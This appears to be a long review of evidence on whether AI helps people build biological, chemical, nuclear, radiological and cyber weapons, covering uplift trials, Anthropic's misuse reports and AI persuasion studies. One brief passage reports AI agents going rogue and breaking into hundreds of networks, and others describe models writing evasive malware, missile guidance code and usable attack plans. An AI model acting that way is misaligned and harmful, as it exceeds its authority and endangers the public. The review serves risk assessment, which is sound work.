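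Reflection's 2026 trial compared Beam, an AI model, with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Twenty people without scientific backgrounds had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, ten using only Beam and ten using only Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans against a list of things a workable plan would need. Beam users averaged 0.4 points and Kimi K3 users averaged 6.6, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

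Reflection was trying to measure marginal risk, and the trial gives weak evidence that Beam adds none beyond Kimi K3. It can't show how much either model helps beyond what the internet provides, because no group worked with the internet alone. Reflection still concluded that neither model gives novices meaningful help. The many scores of zero partly support that, but five hours is a short time, and the person who scored 56 deserves more attention than the average score. One successful attacker is enough to cause an epidemic, so a model that helps one person in ten a great deal and the rest not at all could be more worrying than one that helps all ten slightly.

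A 2025 paper by Brent and McKelvey, which RAND also published, made a much stronger claim than Reflection, in the opposite direction. Citing examples of model answers, they argued that models could already guide a motivated person to develop a biological weapon. That is hard to accept for most novices in 2025, because the Active Site participants had difficulty with harmless tasks. It may be closer to the truth for people with training, but no published laboratory trial appears to have tested them.

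### A trial that would settle the matter

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a completed laboratory trial with 2026 models. Reflection says it is in the early stages of running some. For now, the best evidence about beginners in a laboratory comes from models more than a year old.

A new trial should repeat Active Site's comparison of the internet alone with the internet plus AI, using current models with their safety filters off. If possible, a third group should use the mid-2025 models. People have become more used to AI since then, so without this group it would be hard to tell whether better results came from the newer models or from users' greater experience. All participants would need training in using AI, including how to give it photographs of their work.

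The trial would also need either many more participants or tasks that more people can finish. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling by a standard test, the approximate numbers are:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 15% | 30% | 120 |
| 30% | 60% | 40 |

Recruiting 430 people for each group would be difficult, so it would be better to raise the success rate by giving participants more time. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest splitting the work into parts and letting people attempt each one even if they failed the one before. Researchers could then see whether AI helps at every stage or only at some. Some participants should still attempt the whole process and have to complete each part before starting the next, as an attacker would.

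*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In the Active Site trial, prior experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped people grow cells, but all the participants were close to beginners. A trial with trained biologists would be harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and METR points out that success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure.

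The main obstacle to running such trials is probably finding people who can do it, which METR says is a greater difficulty than the cost. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure of $2.9 million for one leading set of biology exam questions. Four new leading models came out during the trial, so any single trial will be out of date soon after it ends. METR proposes running one about every six months and using quicker tests in between.

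If people did much better with current models than with the older ones, that would support Amodei. If AI removed the planning mistakes but people still failed at the lab work, that would favour the sceptics and give governments reason to watch laboratory robots more closely than chatbots.

Even if AI made novices much better at laboratory work, the danger would not rise by the same proportion. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Some such outbreaks would start with laboratory accidents or trained attackers, and a novice who had mastered the laboratory work would still have to obtain a dangerous pathogen and avoid being caught.

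## Chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, and AI-designed organisms

Trials with novices have dealt mainly with biology. For other weapons, researchers rely on computer demonstrations, past programmes and expert judgement, so their conclusions are less certain.

Bajema and Zarka divide the making of a weapon into research, acquiring materials and equipment, production, weaponisation (turning a material into something that works as a weapon) and delivery. An attacker must complete all five stages. AI helps most with research, much of which already happens on a computer. It helps less with the later stages, partly because much of the data that models would need to learn from is scarce or secret.

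### Chemical weapons

In 2022, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues described an experiment with an AI model that Ekins's company used to design medicines. The model normally avoided toxic molecules, but the team had it look for them instead. In less than six hours, it produced about 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold for predicted toxicity. These included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and unfamiliar molecules predicted to be even more toxic. The team did not make any of them.

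Turning a list like this into a weapon would take much more work. The toxicity figures are predictions, and some of the molecules may be impossible to make or may break down within minutes. If one in 100 were as toxic as predicted, stable and practical to make, a chemist who could make and test one a week would need about two years, on average, to find it, and would be handling potential poisons the whole time. An attacker could avoid this search by choosing an agent whose properties chemists already know.

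The list would therefore be of little use to a novice, who would struggle with the steps after choosing a chemical. Even with trained chemists, Aum Shinrikyo killed only about 20 people with sarin. A government laboratory might benefit more from new molecules, because it would have the means to test them and might want an agent that other countries' detectors would miss.

New molecules would also cause problems for inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, even a new one, but much of the routine checking depends on lists of known chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, asked a group of advisers to study AI. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concluded that AI could reduce the time and expertise needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. The advisers also thought the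 same tools could help the OPCW anticipate threats missing from its lists.

The advisers paid particular attention to automated laboratories, in which AI plans experiments and machines carry them out, sometimes for a customer in another country. These laboratories could reduce the need for tacit knowledge. They could also change the signs investigators look for, because someone who rents time in a remote laboratory doesn't have to recruit a chemist or equip a workshop. For now, such laboratories are mostly in advanced research centres. The advisers want the OPCW to monitor their spread, develop warning signs of misuse and share those signs with member states.

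The group presented these as warnings about what could happen, not as a measurement of what AI has already changed. Bajema and Zarka expected only small gains from AI in chemical weapons, partly because achieving the right purity and stability still takes practical skill and experimentation. An automated laboratory could ease some of the production work, but its owner could see what customers ordered.

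### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Libya's nuclear programme shows that a weapon design is of little use without fissile material. The network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold Libya centrifuge equipment and documents on weapon design. The programme had oil money and state protection, but it was still far from producing a bomb when Libya gave it up in 2003. A chatbot's advice would presumably have helped Libya less than Khan's network did, because it would not have come with any equipment.

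According to Bajema and Zarka, AI might still help a nuclear programme find suppliers, hide purchases, simulate designs, make components more efficiently and improve missile guidance. Nearly all of this would be more useful to a government than to a terrorist group, because a government can train specialised models on its own secret test data and has factories in which to use the results. AI is therefore more likely to strengthen states that already have advanced nuclear programmes than to spread nuclear weapons to small groups.

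Theft is the main exception. A group that stole enough weapons-usable material would avoid the hardest part of the work, so technical advice would matter more. It would still face difficult engineering and an intense search by governments. This possibility makes guarding existing stocks more important.

AI could also help the people trying to stop proliferation. An export-control office might use it to find suspicious patterns across thousands of orders, while a buyer might use it to disguise an order as an ordinary industrial purchase. Nobody has published good evidence on which side gains more. Bajema and Zarka worry more about nuclear-armed states that are trying out AI for early warning and targeting, because a mistake in a crisis could lead to war. That danger is serious, but it does not involve weapons spreading to new states or groups.

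Radiological weapons need no fissile material, and an accident in Brazil shows how little expertise it takes to spread contamination. In 1987, scrap collectors in Goiânia took apart a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic without knowing what was inside. Four people died, about 250 were contaminated, and more than 100,000 went to the authorities to be checked. The accident happened because a strong radioactive source had been left unguarded. Since the collectors spread contamination without any specialist knowledge, AI can add little to this kind of threat, and securing radioactive sources would reduce it more than restricting chatbots.

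The long queues in Goiânia also show how much fear a single radioactive source can cause. Bajema and Zarka point out that AI-generated disinformation could make even a small chemical or biological attack more frightening, and the same would probably be true of a radiological one. AI might therefore do more to increase panic after such an attack than to help anyone carry it out.

### Viruses designed by AI

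Most worries about novices involve germs that already exist. AI can now also help scientists design new ones, though so far the published examples are harmless to people. *AI Generates Viral Genomes* describes how Samuel King and colleagues at the Arc Institute, a nonprofit biology laboratory, and two partner institutions designed viral genomes using models like those behind chatbots but trained on DNA sequences. They released their results in September 2025, and the journal *Science* published them in 2026.

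The team designed bacteriophages, or phages, viruses that infect bacteria. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* stresses that phages do not infect people. According to Scientific American, the model wrote each whole genome in a single pass. That is much harder than designing one gene, because a virus's genes interact and a change to one can disable another.

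About 300 designs yielded 16 working viruses. BlueDot's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025) notes that several were more infectious than the natural viruses the team had based them on. The phages could also kill antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which is one of the main reasons for such work.

How new these viruses are is debatable. A writer on the online forum LessWrong published an alarmed post about the research, then withdrew most of it. In *Guess I was wrong about AIxBio risks*, the writer explains that the generated genomes were all more than 90% similar to those of known phages. On this view, the model produced variations on viruses that already worked in nature, which is much less worrying than inventing a virus.

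That is a good reason not to describe the phages as a new form of life, but the variations were still an achievement. The template has only about 5,400 DNA letters, so a genome that is 90% similar to it can differ in as many as 540 places. Changing 540 letters at random would almost certainly produce a virus that didn't work, so the model must have learned something about which changes go together. This doesn't show whether it could do the same without a close natural relative to imitate, or for a larger virus such as a coronavirus, whose genome is more than five times as long.

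The experiment also shows why such tools are likely to help experts more than novices. King and colleagues knew which virus to start from, which designs were worth building and how to tell whether one had worked. They also had the resources to test about 19 failed designs for every success. A novice given the same model would have a DNA sequence and no way to judge it. Novices also have little need for a new virus when existing ones are dangerous enough. A new virus would matter more to a well-equipped programme aimed at getting around existing vaccines.

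This could change if AI took over more of the expert's role. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor who studies biosecurity, told Scientific American that future AI agents might coach nonexperts in biological design. Bloomfield urged great caution about extending the work to viruses that infect more complex life. The model is already open-source, so its developers can no longer decide who uses it.

Security experts seem to have become more worried about biology in general. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over 100 national security specialists. Seventy percent thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They thought the main threat was that AI would help less-skilled groups and states, and they worried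 more about pandemics than about chemical attacks.

That is a gloomier view than Bajema and Zarka heard from their experts a year earlier. Better models may explain part of the difference. The question asked may also explain some of it, since someone can think that AI "meaningfully" raises a risk and still consider the risk small. Neither group was reporting an experiment, and the phage research doesn't settle their disagreement because it didn't involve novices or dangerous viruses.

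### Cyber weapons

A cyber weapon consists almost entirely of knowledge and software. AI can help an attacker with every step, from finding a flaw to writing a program that exploits it and getting that program into the target's network. The finished program can then be copied for free. An AI agent can also test an attack on a copy of the software, read the error message and try again within seconds, whereas a biologist may wait days to learn that a culture has died. For these reasons, AI has improved faster at hacking than at practical biology, and the ability is likely to spread faster too.

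Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown flaws, made this much clearer in April 2026. CFR's *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI* describes how the model can combine several flaws into an "exploit chain" and take complete control of a system. It also warns of danger to dams, nuclear reactors, food supplies and electricity, many of which depend on very old software. By June, OpenAI had a comparable model, GPT 5.5-Cyber. *'It's a hurricane warning'* (Nickel and Miller, 2026) reported that month that the United States had at most six to 12 months before China could compete with such models, and six months have now passed.

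*The AI Security Landscape*, by the Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI companies), confirms that AI agents can find new security flaws by themselves but says the latest models continue a long trend. In early 2025, researchers predicted that scores on a well-known programming test would rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year, and they were largely right.

Steady progress on a test can lead to a sudden change in what attackers can do. Suppose an attack has five steps and a model's chance of completing each one rises from 60% to 87%. Its chance of completing all five then rises from about 8% to about 50%, even though anyone following the test scores would have seen nothing unusual.

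CIA director John Ratcliffe said that it would not be "misplaced" to call the capabilities of leading AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to AFP's *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* (2026). ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) quotes Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, as saying in December that the agency was tracking "emerging, potentially catastrophic risks", including rogue actors using AI to develop chemical or biological weapons or to attack critical infrastructure.

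Ratcliffe's comparison makes sense if it means that a few countries may gain a powerful means of threatening others, but it is misleading in other ways. A nuclear weapon can destroy a city within seconds, and nobody has shown that an AI model can do anything similar. Nuclear weapons have also spread slowly because uranium is hard to enrich, whereas anyone who steals a model's parameters has the whole model. Defenders can also use the same model to find and repair flaws in their own systems, which is not true of a warhead. The comparison therefore makes AI sound deadlier and easier to contain than it is. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues more generally that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

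Defenders have some time to prepare, and they mostly know how. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* (2026) covers a warning from the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies gave much the same advice they had given for decades, which was to get the basics right and act quickly. That is more reassuring for a software company that can update its products overnight than for a water utility whose pumps depend on a program that its maker stopped supporting years ago.

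### The dispute over cryptography

Cryptography protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. A faster way to solve one of these problems would weaken every system that relies on that problem, even if its software had no bugs.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses of this kind while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and which the US government wants everyone to adopt. They are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

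Official assessments differ on how serious the threat is. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) compares two notices that the US government issued on 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that guard sensitive information. In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true, because replacing cryptography across a whole economy takes years, which can make a threat significant well before it is immediate.

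Accounts also conflict over whether the government tried to stop the research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relayed a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to pause and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported that the Trump administration had requested a pause, but could not establish whether all the companies had agreed. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the NSA was disputing such reports by 8 December.

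The argument for a pause is that China might steal the work, a fear VandeHei attributes to intelligence officials. The companies reply, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both arguments depend on timing. Suppose a rival would need 18 months to find a weakness by itself but only two months if it stole the method, and banks need a year to replace their systems. The banks would finish in time if the research stayed secret, but would be exposed for ten months if it leaked. In this example, the companies' security matters more than whether they pause, provided they have already found enough to justify the warning.

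So far, AI has not given everyone the ability to break this encryption. VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken it but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If that takes a large data centre, only governments and very big companies could do it at first. But the cost would probably fall, and a mathematical method cannot be recalled once it is published. An adversary could also store encrypted messages now and read them later, so moving to the new standards will not protect everything people have already sent.

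### Could a cyberattack kill on a mass scale?

No known cyberattack has come close to causing harm on the scale of an epidemic or a nuclear explosion. In December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within about six hours, partly by operating switches by hand. In 2024, criminals disabled a company that processed blood tests for London hospitals. One of the hospital trusts later found that the long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death.

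A much longer power cut would be more dangerous. When a winter storm caused widespread blackouts in Texas in February 2021, the state officially counted 246 deaths, many from cold. An attacker who could keep the power off across a large region for weeks might kill thousands. But besides finding a flaw in the software, the attacker would have to damage equipment that takes a long time to replace, or keep thwarting engineers as they made repairs.

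An attack on a dangerous industrial site could cause more deaths at once. The leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984 killed thousands of people. In 2017, hackers got into the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, the kind of system whose failure could cause a disaster. The plant shut down and no one was hurt. But the hackers were highly skilled, and such sites usually have physical protections that software cannot switch off, such as pressure-relief valves.

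A cyberattack could in principle kill many people, but this would depend on something outside the computer, such as a store of toxic chemicals or a long spell of freezing weather. AI makes it easier to break into a network, but there is much less evidence that it helps an attacker understand a particular industrial plant well enough to cause a catastrophe. An amateur is more likely to shut the plant down by accident. The more realistic danger from small groups is serious disruption, especially if they attack hospitals during another emergency.

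The table compares the weapons. The last column rates the evidence that the remaining barrier still holds.

| Weapon type | What AI makes easier | Remaining barrier | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Finding toxic molecules and planning how to make them | Starting chemicals, safe production and effective delivery | Moderate: past attacks and expert judgement, but little testing of AI's help |
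| Nuclear | Design, procurement and missile guidance, mainly for states | Fissile material | Strong: a physical requirement that even well-funded states struggle to meet |
| Radiological | Little beyond spreading panic afterwards | Access to strong sources, and limited lethality | Moderate on lethality, weak on AI: few cases and little research |
| AI-designed organisms | Designing variations on known viruses | Expert judgement, laboratory work and repeated testing | Moderate for novices, weak for experts: the main experiment used harmless phages |
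| Cyber | Finding flaws and writing programs that exploit them | Knowledge of the target, and turning disruption into lasting physical harm | Weak: no mass killing so far, but AI's abilities are changing quickly |

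## What terrorists and other attackers have done with AI so far

Sceptics say few attackers want a weapon that kills indiscriminately, while Amodei says AI will help the few who do. By late 2026, police, intelligence agencies and AI companies had caught enough people misusing AI to partly test these claims. Most of them wanted help with things attackers already did, such as spreading propaganda, choosing targets, building ordinary weapons and breaking into computers. There is no publicly confirmed case of terrorists causing mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that AI helped them make.

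### Propaganda

Propaganda suits AI well because it needs no materials and its makers run little physical risk. CSIS expects propaganda and recruitment to be among the most important terrorist uses of AI, with "cumulative rather than revolutionary" results. According to *When AI Agents Recruit The Future of Extremist Radicalisation Online*, translation, image generation and chatbots may remove old obstacles to reaching new audiences. Groups can now publish in dozens of languages without a fluent speaker of each. In October 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, also warned of material tailored to individuals (Reuters, *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK*, 2026).

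Producing more propaganda with AI does not necessarily bring extremists more recruits. But it shows that they readily adopt AI where it saves them work, so a lack of interest in technology is unlikely to be keeping them from other uses.

### Planning and reconnaissance

Some groups have gone well beyond using AI for propaganda. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) describes interviews with former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who said the group had begun using AI years earlier. Juelich concludes that AI is now part of the group's combat and day-to-day operations. The former members' accounts are hard to check, but they suggest that an insurgency in a poor region can adopt AI without waiting for the most advanced models.

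McCallum, the head of MI5, said the agency had "caught terrorists seeking to exploit AI" to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, according to Anadolu's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief*. His statement describes what the suspects were trying to do and doesn't show how much AI helped them. McCallum also announced a new AI Threat Assessment Centre to "separate the bluster from the realities" (Khanna, 2026, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*).

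A few attackers are known to have consulted a chatbot. On 1 January 2025, an American soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, moments after shooting himself. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. In May 2025, a bomber killed himself and injured four others outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Prosecutors said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. They also accused another man of sending him chemicals.

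The Palm Springs case bears on the dispute over motive. The bomber believed that people should not be brought into existence, which puts him closer than most terrorists to Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual". Amodei could cite him as evidence that such people exist and use AI. A sceptic could reply that even he used a conventional weapon, a car bomb. Nobody knows whether he would have chosen a more destructive weapon if he had thought he could make one.

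In February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police because it saw no sign of an imminent attack. The conversations matter more as an early warning than as evidence that ChatGPT helped the attacker.

Police will find chatbot histories on more attackers' phones simply because more people use chatbots. To show that AI made a difference, an investigator would have to work out what the attacker would have done with a search engine. The Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombers sought information available elsewhere, and people built similar bombs long before chatbots existed. AI may have saved them time, but there is little evidence that it made the attacks possible.

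Tests suggest that chatbots will often answer such requests. Juelich reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, got "viable plans" for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published a test of 27 models on almost 2,500 prompts. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026) reports that about a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable help, and that open models stripped of their safety controls complied with almost every request. Neither test compared people using AI with people using only the internet, so the results show how readily the models give help but not how much difference that help makes.

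Planning help may matter most to people with no organisation behind them. Broekaret and Clarke argue that anything that makes preparation easier is especially useful to al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, because they are so decentralised and inspire so many attackers they never meet. Unlike a member of a trained cell, a lone sympathiser may have only a chatbot to ask about a target's layout or security.

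### Missiles, drones and other conventional weapons

The most detailed public account of attackers' use of AI is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including six cases connected with conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

In the Yemeni case, a group in the north of the country had three weapons programmes, for a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km, and a set of missiles that included a hypersonic version. The group used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software, running several copies at once with separate jobs such as coding, research and review. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success,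 and within hours asked Claude why it had failed.

Asking an AI to diagnose a failed rocket test is close to the patient technical support that Amodei fears AI could give to people making biological weapons. But these users already had the hardware and knew how to work with it, so they were not novices. AI replaced a team of programmers. Anthropic found no evidence that the users had fielded a working weapon, but they had built a simulation toolkit that would keep working after the company banned them.

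Anthropic does not name the group. It is natural to suspect a connection to the Houthi movement, which controls most of northern Yemen and has its own missile forces, but only as an inference from geography. The group's identity matters for the larger argument because a unit of an armed movement that governs territory and receives foreign weapons is very different from a few amateurs with a laptop.

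One of the Russian cases better shows what a small group can attempt. Anthropic believes that a freelance team with ties to a regional university, rather than a state body, set out to build a swarm of explosive drones. The software could choose targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. The team trained it on combat footage from Ukraine, tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards. The team claimed to have received money from the Russian defence ministry, but Anthropic could not verify this. Anthropic does not report that the swarm flew.

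Such projects support the argument in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (Fishman 2026, War on the Rocks) that national security experts focus too heavily on catastrophes. Fishman, who used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups, expects small groups to use AI for cheap, targeted attacks from a distance, probably with drones and probably within a few years. He discloses that his company sells safety services to AI developers, which gives him a commercial interest in how they handle misuse.

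His main reason is that terrorists can tolerate errors that an army cannot. A weapon that picks its own targets may hit the wrong person, waste an expensive munition or cause a political scandal. These problems restrain governments, but a group that wants to frighten civilians can accept a drone that only roughly tells one kind of person or vehicle from another. A free open-weight model running on a small computer may be good enough for that. A less capable model is therefore more useful to a terrorist than to an army facing camouflage and countermeasures on a battlefield.

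In 2016 and 2017, the Islamic State dropped small bombs in Iraq and Syria from commercial drones that people steered by radio. AI could let one person operate several drones and could keep a drone on course after it loses its radio link. Fishman recommends electronic countermeasures and discreet physical barriers at likely targets. The barriers may stay useful for longer, because jamming does little to a drone that can fly without a radio link.

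*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, argues that many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical and that terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. This preference is a reason to doubt that they will soon design viruses, but also to expect them to use AI-guided drones once these are as easy to buy and operate as ordinary ones.

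Drones may change terrorism mainly by letting attackers stay far away and survive. Groups that now depend on people willing to die could recruit from the much larger number who are not, and investigators would find it harder to identify who was responsible. A drone attack would not necessarily kill more people than older methods. In Nice in 2016, a man with a lorry and a gun killed 86 people.

A proposal in Breaking Defense (2026) calls for AI companies to treat conventional threats as about as important as weapons of mass destruction. Fishman's argument is about which threats are likely to materialise first, which does not settle how important each one is. If AI led to 20 extra drone attacks a year that killed five people each, 100 people would die annually. If it also added a 0.1% yearly chance of an epidemic that killed a million people, the epidemic would cause an average of 1,000 deaths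 a year, although most decades would pass without one. Companies could reasonably spend more on preventing the epidemic even if they were sure that the drone attacks would come sooner.

Wars may spread the relevant skills. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that more wars outside the great powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, partly through AI-assisted planning. It stresses substantial uncertainty, particularly about biological attacks.

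### Cyberattacks

AI has made the clearest difference to computer crime and espionage. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group, consistent with a known state espionage operation, that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected one of the group's tools, AI agents rewrote the tool until it evaded detection. This gave the group a way to shorten the time defenders usually gain by learning to recognise an attacker's software.

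Criminals have also benefited from AI. Anthropic linked several operators to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One used a single stolen login credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another took data belonging to roughly 200 customers of a software firm. AI agents did nearly all the work in a theft that took login data from more than 40 organisations over about 34 hours.

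Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its cases support a slightly narrower claim, that AI lets one person do work that used to take a team. Some of the attackers were already experienced criminals, and Anthropic did not compare them with similar criminals working without AI. Still, it would have been hard for one person to attack so many victims so quickly without AI.

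These attackers wanted secrets or money. None of the intrusions is known to have killed anyone, although one criminal group claimed it could control electric-car chargers in customers' homes. The attackers' motives help explain why this kind of misuse has grown fastest. Unlike someone making a biological weapon, a thief who uses AI can expect to be paid within days and may stay out of prison.

Some intrusions in 2026 had no human attacker. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that AI agents built by four leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, went rogue and broke into hundreds of business and government networks in the United States and Australia. These incidents are evidence of what the software can do, but not of what terrorists want.

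### Research that could support biological weapons

Anthropic's report also includes five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that could support weapons development:

| Subject | Who was doing the research | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Researchers planning work at a military institute | Filters blocked a grant application, but Claude later helped edit the results |
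| Bird flu | A researcher in a credible institution | Anthropic's weakest models gave mostly clerical help over several weeks |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | A state-associated disease laboratory | Claude drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| Venoms | A state-supported programme seeking painkillers and other medicines | Claude helped build a catalogue of venom components and a system for refining them |
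| Toxins | A national research programme | Claude helped redesign toxins on a computer and write progress reports |

All the users were working scientists, and Anthropic writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It withheld their names, institutions and countries. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* says researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which goes further than Anthropic did. The Associated Press account in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* is closer to Anthropic's account, describing research that could have led to such weapons. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that nobody can verify Anthropic's claims. The complaint is fair, because outsiders cannot check a case without knowing who or what it involved.

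The scientists hid their identities or locations, but this is weak grounds for suspicion because Anthropic does not offer its services in their countries. They would have had to hide even to study a vaccine. A stronger reason for concern is that the toxin researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions in official progress reports vague. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

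These cases therefore provide little evidence about the disturbed loner in Amodei's argument. The people involved have training, laboratories and government support, so the cases are more relevant to whether AI could strengthen a state programme. They also show how hard it is to infer a motive from a technical question. Anthropic's filters let most of the venom and toxin work through because they are designed to keep novices away from known weapons, and the same research could lead to a medicine.

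McCallum said the misuse of AI that worried him most was terrorists using it to develop biological weapons, but called the threat "not yet realized". CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) quotes him as worrying that "comparatively low sophistication actors" could gain new abilities if governments fail to set effective limits. MI5 has secret intelligence that companies and academics lack, so its statement is among the better evidence that no such attack has been close to success in Britain, though it is weaker evidence about how many people would like to carry one out.

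The known cases fit the sceptics' account of motive somewhat better than Amodei's. People who misuse AI have mostly pursued money, military advantage or familiar kinds of violence. But anyone who asked a chatbot about a biological weapon, was refused and gave up would probably never appear in a published case. It would help to know how many untrained people make such requests and how many persist after a refusal.

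### How much the absence of an attack proves

A developer sees only its own users. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common each kind of misuse is. Blocking people can lead them to use other models, where the developer can no longer see what they do. The platform that served the chikungunya researchers began sending requests to another company's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with any developer, and the police may learn of it only if they seize the machine.

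Time is an even greater limitation. The record so far is a very poor guide to AI's effect on rare catastrophes, because decades without an attack are weak evidence about the baseline risk, and a few years are even weaker evidence about whether AI has changed it. If AI had raised the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 3%, the chance of two years without one would fall only from about 98% to about 94%. The record is a good guide to AI's effect on cybercrime, which is common enough for a change to be much easier to notice. If criminals used to break into 100 companies a year and now break into 300, investigators will see the difference within months.

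Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" in *Dark Speculation* for inferring future risks only from past experience. They propose that analysts systematically imagine catastrophes and refine those scenarios before estimating the risk. This can reveal dangers that nobody has yet experienced, though a vivid scenario is not evidence that an event is likely.

Terrorists can also be slow to adopt a technology and then catch up quickly. Fishman recalls that in 2007 he and his colleagues wondered why al-Qaeda was making so little use of social media. Three years later, the group was well into adopting it.

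In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026). The paper makes nine testable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI's help may happen. As a pre-mortem, it imagines that the attack has already happened and works backwards to the causes, examining which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to it.

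Stephen Casper told Pazzanese that an attack would count as major if it caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The anthrax letters of 2001 would count as major by that standard even though they killed five people, because the FBI put the total damage at more than $1 billion.

Casper expects the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. An attack using a well-protected closed model would prove him wrong, provided that people had agreed beforehand on what "well-protected" means. Otherwise, anyone could call the safeguards poor because they had failed. Investigators would also need to establish which model the attacker had used, which could be very difficult if it ran on the attacker's own computer. Because the predictions are about how an attack would happen, further years without one would neither confirm nor refute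 them.

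## What studies show about AI, persuasion and trust

Chatbots can change people's political opinions in experiments that pay participants to talk to them, but the one long trial in everyday use found a much smaller effect. There is less evidence about trust, partly because it changes over years and for many reasons at once, which makes it harder to study than an opinion recorded before and after a ten-minute conversation.

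### Persuasion in experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest sets of experiments on AI persuasion. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models. The models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants moved about 9 points further towards the model's position than a control group did.

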